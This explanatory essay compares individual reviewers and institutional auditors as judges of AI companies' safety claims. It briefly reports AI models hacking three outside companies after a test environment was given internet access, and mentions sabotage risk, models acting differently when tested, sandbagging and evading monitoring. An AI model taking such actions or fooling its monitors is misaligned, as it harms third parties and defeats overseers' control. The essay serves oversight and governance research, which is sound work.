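# Individual Reviewers and Institutional Auditors as Judges of AI Companies' Safety Claims

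## What is being judged, and who does the judging

In third-party assessments of AI safety, outsiders examine what an AI company says about the risks of its own models. The companies are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose systems. For some years they have let selected outsiders test models before release. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies committed to giving independent evaluators access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, examines this change.

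Either a named reviewer or an institutional auditor can judge an AI company's safety claims. A named reviewer is a person who signs a judgement and whose own reputation backs it. An institutional auditor is a firm, a nonprofit institute or an agency that issues a judgement under its own name, which many people share. People who write about AI governance disagree over which deserves more trust, and some think the choice matters much less than who picks the judge and pays for the work.

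### Safety claims and risk reports

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or practice keeps a given risk acceptably low. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, gives the example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A risk report is a longer document in which a developer presents its evidence and argument about its models' risks.

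In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a pilot risk report on sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine pathways to such a catastrophe and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the drafts and published its own judgment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that Anthropic argued its claim would hold for future models within a stated scope, as well as for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two models under discussion.

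Nobody can check a claim like that by talking to Claude. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert scheming against their developers, gives the reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model could do its worst damage inside the company, long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

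Developers could publish more than they do, but not everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's remedy is to show this information to outsiders and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

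Many safety claims are too vague to be usefully judged true or false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this point about loss of control, the risk that humans become unable to direct or stop AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the field needs outsiders to produce evidence more than it needs them to verify companies' current claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes to build each assessment around claims that an evaluator can verify or falsify. That seems workable for a narrow claim, such as that a filter blocks a certain class of request. For a claim about catastrophe, Cotra is probably right that the methods of measurement do not yet exist, and anyone assessing such a claim will have to rely on judgement rather than measurement.

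### Producing facts and weighing them

In notes on third-party risk assessment from 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes two jobs that outside assessors do. Fact generation means producing new evidence, for example by testing a model. Evidence analysis means judging whether existing evidence supports a claim.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes using outsiders both to generate facts and to review evidence the company produced itself. Before the release of GPT-5, outside teams ran their own tests on early versions of the model, including a test of virology skills from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the worry was that a malicious user might retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI did the retraining itself to see how bad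 the result could get, then gave outside assessors several weeks with its methods and results. They analysed the evidence and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI did not ask them to repeat the experiments because, it said, few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and skill.

Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both jobs. They seem to him to need different skills, and he sees little gain in having the people who try to break into a company's computers work alongside those who write the overall verdict. He also expects that once the risks become serious, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and the companies will generate the rest. The people who weigh the evidence will then be several steps removed from those who took the measurements. He finds it odd that widely cited papers treat the two jobs as one, and he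 names *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) as an example. That paper, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for outsiders with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims.

The argument for keeping the jobs together is that paper review misses some problems. A reviewer who works from documents can find weak inferences, selective use of data, or places where a lack of evidence for a risk is treated as evidence that the risk is absent. But the documents describe a safeguard's intended design, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and only at a single moment, so the system in operation may differ.

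The distinction between evidence analysis and fact generation matters a good deal when choosing between individuals and institutions. One capable person can find the weak point in an argument in a few weeks, but cannot easily run a large testing programme. Individual reviewers are therefore suited mainly to evidence analysis. Much of the argument for institutions draws on fact generation, which nobody seriously proposes that individuals do alone.

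Evidence analysis also leaves more room for honest disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Public and private grounds

Shlegeris also distinguishes conclusions that rest on published facts from those that rest on private ones. He calls the second practice "evidence-laundering", a term he does not mean as an insult and expects to replace. His test is whether the conclusion relied on facts that the assessor did not state. Assessors are evidence-laundering if they report that things look fine based on private facts, but not if they report a plain fact that readers cannot check, since readers then need only believe that the assessor is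 not lying.

The secrets can belong to the company or to the assessor, who may for example keep test questions private. Shlegeris sorts a number of real assessments on these lines, including work by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):

| Assessment | Job | Unstated facts behind the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Fact generation | The assessor's |
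| Attempts by hired testers to break a company's security | Fact generation | The company's |
| CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Fact generation | None |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Evidence analysis | The company's |
| Redwood's review of OpenAI's training on models' written reasoning | Evidence analysis | None |

A reader who distrusts the judge can redo the reasoning when the facts are public, so the verdict is as credible as the argument for it. If the facts are private, the reader must trust that the judge saw what was there and weighed it sensibly, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the judge's credibility.

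The clearest current example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models, on well-specified tasks, at around twice the earlier rate. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material before publication, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't see the redacted evidence or how METR chose among the interpretations. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), writing as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

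The kind of judge does not determine whether a judgment rests on public or private information. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. METR relied mostly on public information in that engagement and mostly on private information in another a few months later, because the terms and subjects of the two engagements differed.

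Cotra argues for publishing evidence partly because it lets others judge the evaluators. If evaluators must show what they relied on and how they analysed it, other scientists can tell which are competent, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly one. She concedes that full openness is not achievable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

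Judges who work only from public facts must decide how to score what a company hasn't disclosed. If they fill the gaps with a best guess, a company benefits from hiding bad information. If they mark the company down, its staff can dismiss the result as ignorant. Shlegeris reports that this happened to AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard. It rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind then found the scorecard less credible.

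His remaining distinctions matter less here. Assessors may judge present risk or a company's readiness for later risk, and judging readiness forces them to take contentious views about the future. They may also make companies easy or hard to compare. Comparison puts pressure on companies that lag behind, but it makes companies warier of sharing private information.

### The range of judges

The individual reviewer whom nobody appointed is at one end of the range of judges. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, working from the public text, and published his opinion under his own name. He notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic has the power to request an outside review of the company's report but had not used it.

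A panel of named people would pool several such judgements. The closest example in OpenAI's account is a group of biology experts it invited to try their own scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much the model helped. But OpenAI reported the exercise in its own documents, which is different from a panel signing and publishing a joint verdict.

An institute can also send a person. Shlegeris lists one such exercise under the name of David Rein of METR, who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, though the depth of that access varies. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but complains that they provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

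Other judges are organisations that speak in their own name. METR is a nonprofit. Accenture, which Anthropic also lists among its evaluators, is a large commercial consultancy. Many people model their idea of AI audits on the work of accounting firms, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for such audits. Government bodies differ from these organisations because they need not depend on developers' goodwill. CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek without its cooperation because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models.

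### Five questions in place of one

Asking whether a judge is an individual or an institution combines at least five questions: who signs the judgement, who employs the judge, who appoints the judge, who pays, and who is liable if the judgement is careless. In a single case, the answer to some of these can be an individual and the answer to others an institution.

On paper, METR's November assessment was an institutional audit. METR signed it and employed the people who did the work, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Unlike a commercial auditor, METR took no fee, so its donors covered the costs, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis. But METR could do the work only because Anthropic chose to let it in, much as companies choose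 their commercial auditors. Anyone who cites the assessment as evidence for or against institutions has to say which of these features explains its strengths or weaknesses.

OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy, so an assessor who signs a report is signing a text that the company has cleared. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) measures independence by whether the developer decides which systems an outside assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the answer reaches the public.

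Independence in the full sense means freedom from such control and from financial, career and personal ties that could bias a judgement. Its opposite is capture, in which a judge comes to serve the party being judged. Payment is the most familiar cause. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for the same rule. It also calls for developers not to own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it.

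Critics regard rules of this sort as too narrow. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) faults the Forum's longer standard for omitting pending job offers, donors with stakes in AI companies, and the evaluator's hope of being invited to do the next assessment. None of these is a fee, and each can influence an individual as easily as an organisation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. A developer free to choose its judge can also pick the one it expects to be most lenient, a practice known as auditor shopping.

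Liability is the least developed question so far. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published cover publication and confidentiality, but not who is liable for a negligent verdict.

### Three positions

Supporters of named reviewers argue that a person who signs a verdict and cannot blame colleagues has the strongest reason to get it right. Others prefer firms and institutes, arguing that a shared name, common procedures and colleagues who check each other's work make verdicts more consistent and harder to influence. A third group cares most about who appoints and pays the judge. They argue that neither kind of reputation will keep a judge independent for long if the developer chooses the judge, controls the access and funds the work.

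In reputation pooling, many people share one name, and each gains or loses by what the others do. The first two positions differ on whether this makes colleagues police one another or lets a careless one hide. They also differ on whether signing changes how carefully people work, how much a verdict depends on who gives it, and whether an injured party is better off suing a person or a firm. The third position differs from both on where the pressure on a judge comes from. Changing whose name is on the verdict will do little if the pressure comes mostly through fees and access, and having someone independent pay the judge will not remove it if it comes as much through friendships and hopes of a job.

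## The case for named individual reviewers

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that named people, rather than firms or institutes, should judge AI companies' safety claims. The closest is a short forum post, *Akash's Shortform*, in which Akash suspects that people could do a disproportionate amount of good by evaluating the companies' plans and publicly criticising companies that break their commitments. The rest of the case has to come from a law professor's work on finance and the practice of the few people who have reviewed AI companies under their own names.

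A reviewer who signs a verdict can't use an institution's name to avoid personal responsibility for it. Few people can judge these claims, so it makes sense to ask them directly. A single author can disagree, and can state a degree of confidence, without needing a committee's agreement. And someone who doesn't depend on audit work for income can risk annoying the company.

### Macey on firms and people

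The idea that a brand gives cover comes from Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor. In *The Death of Corporate Reputation* (2013), he argues that reputation in finance has moved from firms to the people who work in them. In an interview about the book, The American Interest's *The End of Reputation* (2013), he describes the theory he thinks has failed. According to that theory, a profit-maximising firm spends money on its reputation until the cost equals the expected benefit. The theory explains why auditors and credit rating agencies exist. Investors have no reason to trust an unfamiliar company, so the company hires an auditor they already trust.

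The publisher's summary of his chapter on accountants, O'Reilly's *The New, Post-Reputation Wall Street*, describes auditors as renting out their reputations. A client can borrow more cheaply when a respected auditor's name is on its accounts, and the auditor can charge up to the amount the client saves. An auditor that approved false accounts would damage its own reputation.

In an essay for *Corporate Reputation Roundtable* (Balleisen, Clarke and colleagues, 2013), Macey illustrates the theory with Bankers Trust, a large New York bank. In 1994 two corporate clients sued the bank, claiming that it had sold them risky derivatives without explaining the risks. The release of 6,500 taped conversations then showed that its traders did not care about their clients' interests. Corporate clients stopped dealing with the bank, and it lost its top officers and finally its independence. A couple of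 decades later, Macey writes, the leading firms in finance routinely did things at least as serious, settled with the government for hundreds of millions of dollars, and continued to flourish.

Henderson (2013), reviewing the book for the magazine *Regulation*, explains that a person's reputation now depends less on their firm's because it has become easier to find out about a particular banker or lawyer. Colleagues therefore have less reason to watch one another. Accounting firms weakened that reason further when they changed from general partnerships to limited liability partnerships, which reduced each partner's financial stake in the others' work. Macey also blames regulation. When rules require many investors to buy only bonds rated by one of a few approved agencies, those agencies have customers whether or not anyone trusts them.

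Macey told Westfair Online that institutional reputation is "a thing of the past" and that what matters now is clients' opinion of the particular professional they deal with. He also said that a bad reputation puts a firm out of business only where there is competition, and he thinks the major accounting firms don't face enough of it. Few organisations can evaluate frontier AI models, so competition may be missing there too. If he is right, a reader learns rather little from the name of an institute on a safety verdict and should ask who did the work.

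Macey's history is open to doubt. A review in HuffPost argues that he never establishes that reputation used to be so powerful. Former Bankers Trust staff found work throughout finance, and one went on to run Credit Suisse First Boston. Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor writing in the same roundtable as Macey, offers evidence that firms' reputations still mattered a few years after Bankers Trust. Xerox began inflating its earnings in 1997 and lost about $5 billion in market value when investors found out. Karpoff attributes $1 billion of that loss to the correction of its inflated share price, $500 million to fines and a legal settlement, and the remaining $3.5 billion to lost reputation. But Xerox was the company being audited, so its losses don't show what happens to a careless auditor.

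Karpoff also found that firms lose almost no reputation when they pollute, because the people they harm are mostly not their customers. That finding seems more relevant to AI than the Xerox case, because most of the people whom a bad safety verdict would endanger don't hire the judge.

Macey's examples also raise problems for anyone who wants to rely on personal reputation. O'Reilly's *Individual Reputation Unhinged from the Firm* summarises Macey's chapter on Michael Milken, the bond trader whose bank, Drexel Burnham Lambert, collapsed. Milken and his colleagues left with many millions of dollars. This shows that people can escape a firm's disgrace, but not that concern for their own reputations keeps them honest. Henderson, however, thinks Milken's reputation worked as it should, because clients judged him by the quality of his work and thought little of the case against him. Macey says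 that people now have several reputations at once, and that outsiders may despise a trader whose colleagues admire him for the money he makes. A reviewer of AI companies could similarly have a high standing among safety researchers that carries no weight with ministers or insurers.

Roy Shapira, replying to Macey in ProMarket, warns that claims about the strength of reputation are hard to prove. As a simpler explanation for the scandals, he suggests that the gains from cheating grew until no loss of reputation could outweigh them. If so, replacing the firm's name with a person's would help little, because the person faces the same temptation. Macey gives readers good reason to want to know who reached a verdict, but much weaker support for the idea that people judge more honestly when others know who they are. Other professions have better evidence on that.

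### A review with one author

In 2026 OpenAI discovered a mistake in how it had trained some of its models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores that other programs give its work. Some of those programs could read the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read that reasoning to monitor their models, and they worry that scoring it will make it less revealing. OpenAI investigated and concluded in a post that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

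Buck Shlegeris wrote Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* in the first person, after OpenAI staff had sent Redwood an early draft of their investigation before publication and discussed it in detail with staff there. He wanted to try this kind of review because he expects AI companies to need outside checks on whether their evidence supports their claims about risk.

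Shlegeris mostly agreed with OpenAI. He said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that hearing of the mistake would have given him about the risk of deploying the affected models. He also described another kind of harm that OpenAI had not emphasised and called it plausible but unlikely, adding "3%?" in brackets, with the question mark showing that the figure was a rough guess.

The reviewer doesn't say how large his original concern was, so nobody can convert the 80% into a level of risk, and he shows no calculation behind it. Another reviewer might well have given a different number for the same draft. Still, readers learn more from the figure than from a statement that he broadly agrees. An institute could publish such figures too, but it is harder because several people have to jointly endorse one number, and a vaguer phrase is often easiest to agree on.

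Shlegeris was equally specific about what he had not seen. He said the most important fact missing from the post was how much computing power OpenAI had used for this training. He explained that the figure was commercially sensitive and that the post's authors definitely knew it. He also reported that OpenAI staff thought one of his hypothetical scenarios was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Readers therefore know where the gaps are and roughly how much they matter.

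When Shlegeris wrote the first version of his review, he struggled to evaluate some key claims because OpenAI's post lacked crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to all of his most important questions. He had no power to demand this, but OpenAI had asked for his opinion and was willing to act on it. A company that wanted only an endorsement could have published the draft unchanged.

He then considered how much his verdict depended on the information that was still missing, and described three ways of treating it:

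| Treatment of missing information | What the reader supposes | How OpenAI's post looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming the best | The gaps would probably support the company's conclusion | Very reasonable |
| Ignoring undefended evidence | Only the information provided counts | A bit worse, because in several places staff call something fine on evidence they don't share |
| Assuming the worst | The company reports selectively in order to persuade | "Absolutely not convincing" |

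His own verdict came closest to the middle row. The table suggests a way to avoid the problem that the AI Lab Watch scorecard had with Google's undisclosed security measures. A scorecard needs one mark in each box, so its author has to choose one treatment. A reviewer who writes in prose can report all three and let readers choose according to how much they trust the company. An institute could do the same, so this argument supports prose reviews as much as it supports individual reviewers.

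Shlegeris did not work alone. The review is on his nonprofit's website, and he credits two colleagues, Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt, with substantial contributions. The judgement is in his voice, but he had the backing of an institution with other experts to consult.

Shlegeris published the review the week after OpenAI shared the draft. A week or so was enough to review a single post with a couple of main arguments, but it would not be enough for a risk report that covers a company's models, safeguards and internal procedures. METR's November assessment of Anthropic would have taken one person about six months, and someone with another job can rarely spare that much time.

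### Where the expertise is

Shlegeris had to know how this sort of training works, and what the published research on it does and doesn't show, to see that the missing figure mattered. Few people outside the companies know both, which is a good reason to seek out particular individuals. But the rarest expertise is inside the companies under review, so even an able outside reviewer has less of it than the people whose work he is checking. Shlegeris remarks of one technical assumption in his review that the teams who do this training at the leading companies probably know much more than he does.

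The scarcity of experts favours individual review mainly where the right people won't take a job at an institute, because an institute can hire the rest. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is unlikely to become a full-time auditor, but he has served on a panel that graded AI companies.

### Who can afford to displease

Outside assessors often depend on the companies they assess. A reader of Buck Shlegeris's notes on third-party risk assessment compared such assessors to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and kept quiet about its fraud because Enron was too big a client to lose. Shlegeris found this conflict of interest concerning but replied that Redwood mostly escapes it. If the developers refused to have official dealings with Redwood, he wrote, it would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Such a refusal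 would be a greater threat to an organisation that mainly tests models under agreements with their developers.

Redwood does, however, have an interest in doing more reviews. Shlegeris ended the introduction to his review by inviting staff at other frontier companies to get in touch if they wanted similar ones, and critics of evaluators count the hope of being asked back among the ties they object to. That hope seems a weaker tie than a fee the reviewer depends on for income. Individuals also have ties that an accounting firm may not. Akash thinks people are right to expect that a reputation for criticising the companies will end any chance of a job there, and the field is so small that a reviewer is likely to know some of the people under review.

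AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman started in April 2024, came about as close as possible to judgement by one independent person. He collected actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and evaluated several companies on that basis. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". Stein-Perlman had no clients who could withdraw their business and didn't need a colleague's approval for his scores.

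This left him free to be candid about his own work. When he later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, Stein-Perlman admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, then, there were so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. A firm that sold ratings would be unlikely to talk about its product this way.

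Stein-Perlman's independence did not give him influence over every company. In an *AI Lab Watch* post that called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful", he noted that the company had not replied. He also thought that even a much improved version of the site would get little public attention. He wrote that a version designed for attention would need the backing of a credible organisation and scoring by experts whose standing outsiders could recognise, ideally according to a set process. That is a substantial concession from someone who had tried to do the job alone. People who can't assess an argument themselves look for signs that the reviewer is worth listening to, and a little-known person can offer few of them.

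Stein-Perlman last updated the scorecard on 15 September 2025. The site had tracked the companies for less than a year and a half, and nobody had a duty to continue it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, incorporates AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research in its own ratings. The institute's staff had to add research that came out after the updates stopped, as well as research by companies that Stein-Perlman hadn't covered.

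### A panel of seven

Those ratings are close to the project Stein-Perlman said was needed. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven named experts graded nine companies. They included Russell, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a company's models before release and how well it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public. To fill gaps, the staff sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed. The reviewers then gave each company letter grades in whichever of six areas matched their expertise. They could weight the indicators within an area as they saw fit and add comments. The institute averaged the reviewers'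 grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4, a C+. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all failed, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

A panel like this deals with two of the weaknesses of individual review. Busy people can take part because someone else assembles the evidence, and the project doesn't end when a reviewer loses interest. Trager was new to this edition, but the rest of the panel was largely unchanged.

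But the panel gives up much of what made individual review attractive. The institute publishes the reviewers' names but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't find out who thought Anthropic deserved a C+ or who disagreed. The report also quotes the reviewers without saying who said what. Averaging conceals disagreement too, since on the Index's scale an A and an F average to a C, just as two Cs do. A reviewer who gave a careless or eccentric grade would lose nothing by it, because nobody outside the process could tell. The seven reviewers lend their reputations to the Index as a whole, much as partners do to a firm.

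These reviewers are free to displease the companies. They have posts at universities and nonprofits, the institute chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, and they gave no company an overall grade above a C+. But the low grades could equally reflect beliefs the reviewers already held and may share with the institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Mistral also objected to the approach, telling Axios that the Index penalises its practice of releasing models that customers can modify and fit with their own safety controls.

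The panel has no more power than Shlegeris or Stein-Perlman to make a company reveal anything. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. The institute can at least count silence against a company, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in early surveys and that the latest was already affecting their internal discussions, though he is hardly neutral. The Index also acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are true. Anthropic let METR examine evidence that no member of the panel could ask to see, although it had no more legal duty to give access to METR than to Russell.

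## The case for audit firms and institutes

A company that won't show its files to a panel of professors may still show them to METR, partly because an organisation can do more to keep them secret. According to an outline METR (2026) published in February, its researchers can see records only from models they have permission to work on, and its computers run only approved software. Professors can sign the same confidentiality agreement, but few have safeguards like these.

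An organisation can also keep reviewing after individual staff leave. AI Lab Watch ended when its only author stopped updating it, whereas METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. Someone at METR can compare Anthropic's latest argument with the previous one even if the earlier reviewer has left.

Supporters of firms and institutes add that an organisation can employ people with different expertise, have them check one another's work and hold them to standards that other auditors share. An outside body could also strike off a bad auditor. Much of this does not yet exist for AI, so supporters are largely arguing for something they would like to build.

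### Two near-misses

In August METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the researcher's software turned off the login check, and the server held a key to METR's account for one developer's public models. An intruder asked an agent for the key and got it. Over three weeks the intruder used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR. METR's staff were so accustomed to heavy use and odd error messages that they didn't notice for some time.

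In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished test results, which mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the route and reported it. The hackers had tried it in passing, but METR found no sign that they had obtained anything. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

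This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing it to several AI companies it works with. But an outside security firm checked METR's findings on the March theft. That theft began with one person's server, so an institute's rules protect secrets only when its staff follow them. Still, METR could call in investigators and tighten its rules, and a reviewer working alone might never have discovered the loss.

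The May attack is the more serious warning. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's work that spring involved the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hackers who broke into METR during that work might get material from all four companies, so METR is a far better target than an individual reviewer.

### What an audit would cover

The most detailed plan for AI audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues published in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Brundage was launching the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute does not aim to do audits itself, apart from some pilots. But several of his co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations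 that might, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in creating demand for audits.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit in general as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Its purpose is to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. A frontier AI auditor both verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Without the second task, a developer could pass by claiming very little, for instance that it had thought about safety before a release. Both tasks depend on non-public information, so testing a product from outside does not count as an audit.

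The risks to cover are misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because a correct finding about one part of it can be badly misleading. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might clear the best-known model while staff use a riskier version internally. The developer might change a filter the week after the test. Or it might protect its public service well but carelessly store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An auditor has to understand models, computer security, hardware and how the company makes decisions to catch all of these problems. No one person is expert in all of these fields, so this is where the argument for an institution is strongest.

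### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can establish, and the public tends to expect too much of them. People often believe, for example, that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how confident the auditor is and what readers must still take on trust. The level is not a grade for the company, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are terrible.

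| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The system examined has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The company's evidence holds up where the auditor sampled it, and the system examined is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
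| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and its main safety arguments survive direct checks | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it would cheat at every opportunity | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

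The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and they suggest that governments might one day need it to check an agreement between the United States and China. They thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods of January 2026, but guessed that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

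One obstacle to the higher levels is that the developer doesn't want to release its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions and prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI and Google avoided both disclosures. They put the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI's encrypted questions into a sealed computing environment at Google, after both had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers from its test. The pilot put one set of safety questions to one model, which is much less than an audit of a company, but it suggests that auditors will not always have to choose between access and secrecy.

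### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its public chatbot gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, because the model has little relevant skill and a filter blocks dangerous requests.

At AAL-1, a small team gets a few weeks with the model. The team can turn the filter off to see what information the model can give, then turn it back on and try to get around it. They use test questions that the developer hasn't seen, read some of its documents and interview a few key staff. If they find nothing, they can report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the chatbot gives reliable help with such weapons. They have to trust the developer's claim that customers get the same model and filter. They also can't tell whether the developer ran its own tests ten times and reported the best result.

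At AAL-2, the auditors have months. They repeat some of the developer's tests and sample its testing records, which would probably expose selective reporting. They look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on tests. They also compare statistical patterns in its output with those of the chatbot on sale, to confirm that the two are the same. They read the records of the release decision and ask staff in several departments how it was really made. They might then report that they had reproduced the developer's results, that customers use the model they examined and that the developer followed its own release rules.

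Auditors at AAL-2 assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could still miss an unfiltered version that staff use internally and never mentioned.

Auditors spend most of the extra months showing that the developer's evidence is genuine. That work does much less to show that a model which fails a set of test questions would also be useless to a trained biologist who worked with it for a year. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check that tests measure what they are supposed to, but that is a scientific problem that better access won't solve. An AAL-4 audit could prove that a company had honestly run a poor test. The assurance levels are best read as a scale of how hard it would be for the company to fool the auditor, and readers have to judge the underlying science separately.

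A real case shows how much the lower audit levels miss. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, some months before, its models had hacked three other companies because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. Anthropic found out only when it went back through its records. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about this only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. They argue for independent institutions that could discover such incidents. But an AAL-1 audit would almost certainly have missed the break-ins, and an AAL-2 audit would have found them only if it happened to sample the right logs. Catching them reliably would take something like the continuous monitoring of AAL-3.

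### Who answers for the work

Even a large institute may lack some of the specialists it needs to audit a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors hire one another as subcontractors under a lead auditor. The lead auditor would be responsible for the entire audit, including its scope, its conclusions, and any careless mistakes by, for example, a biosecurity subcontractor.

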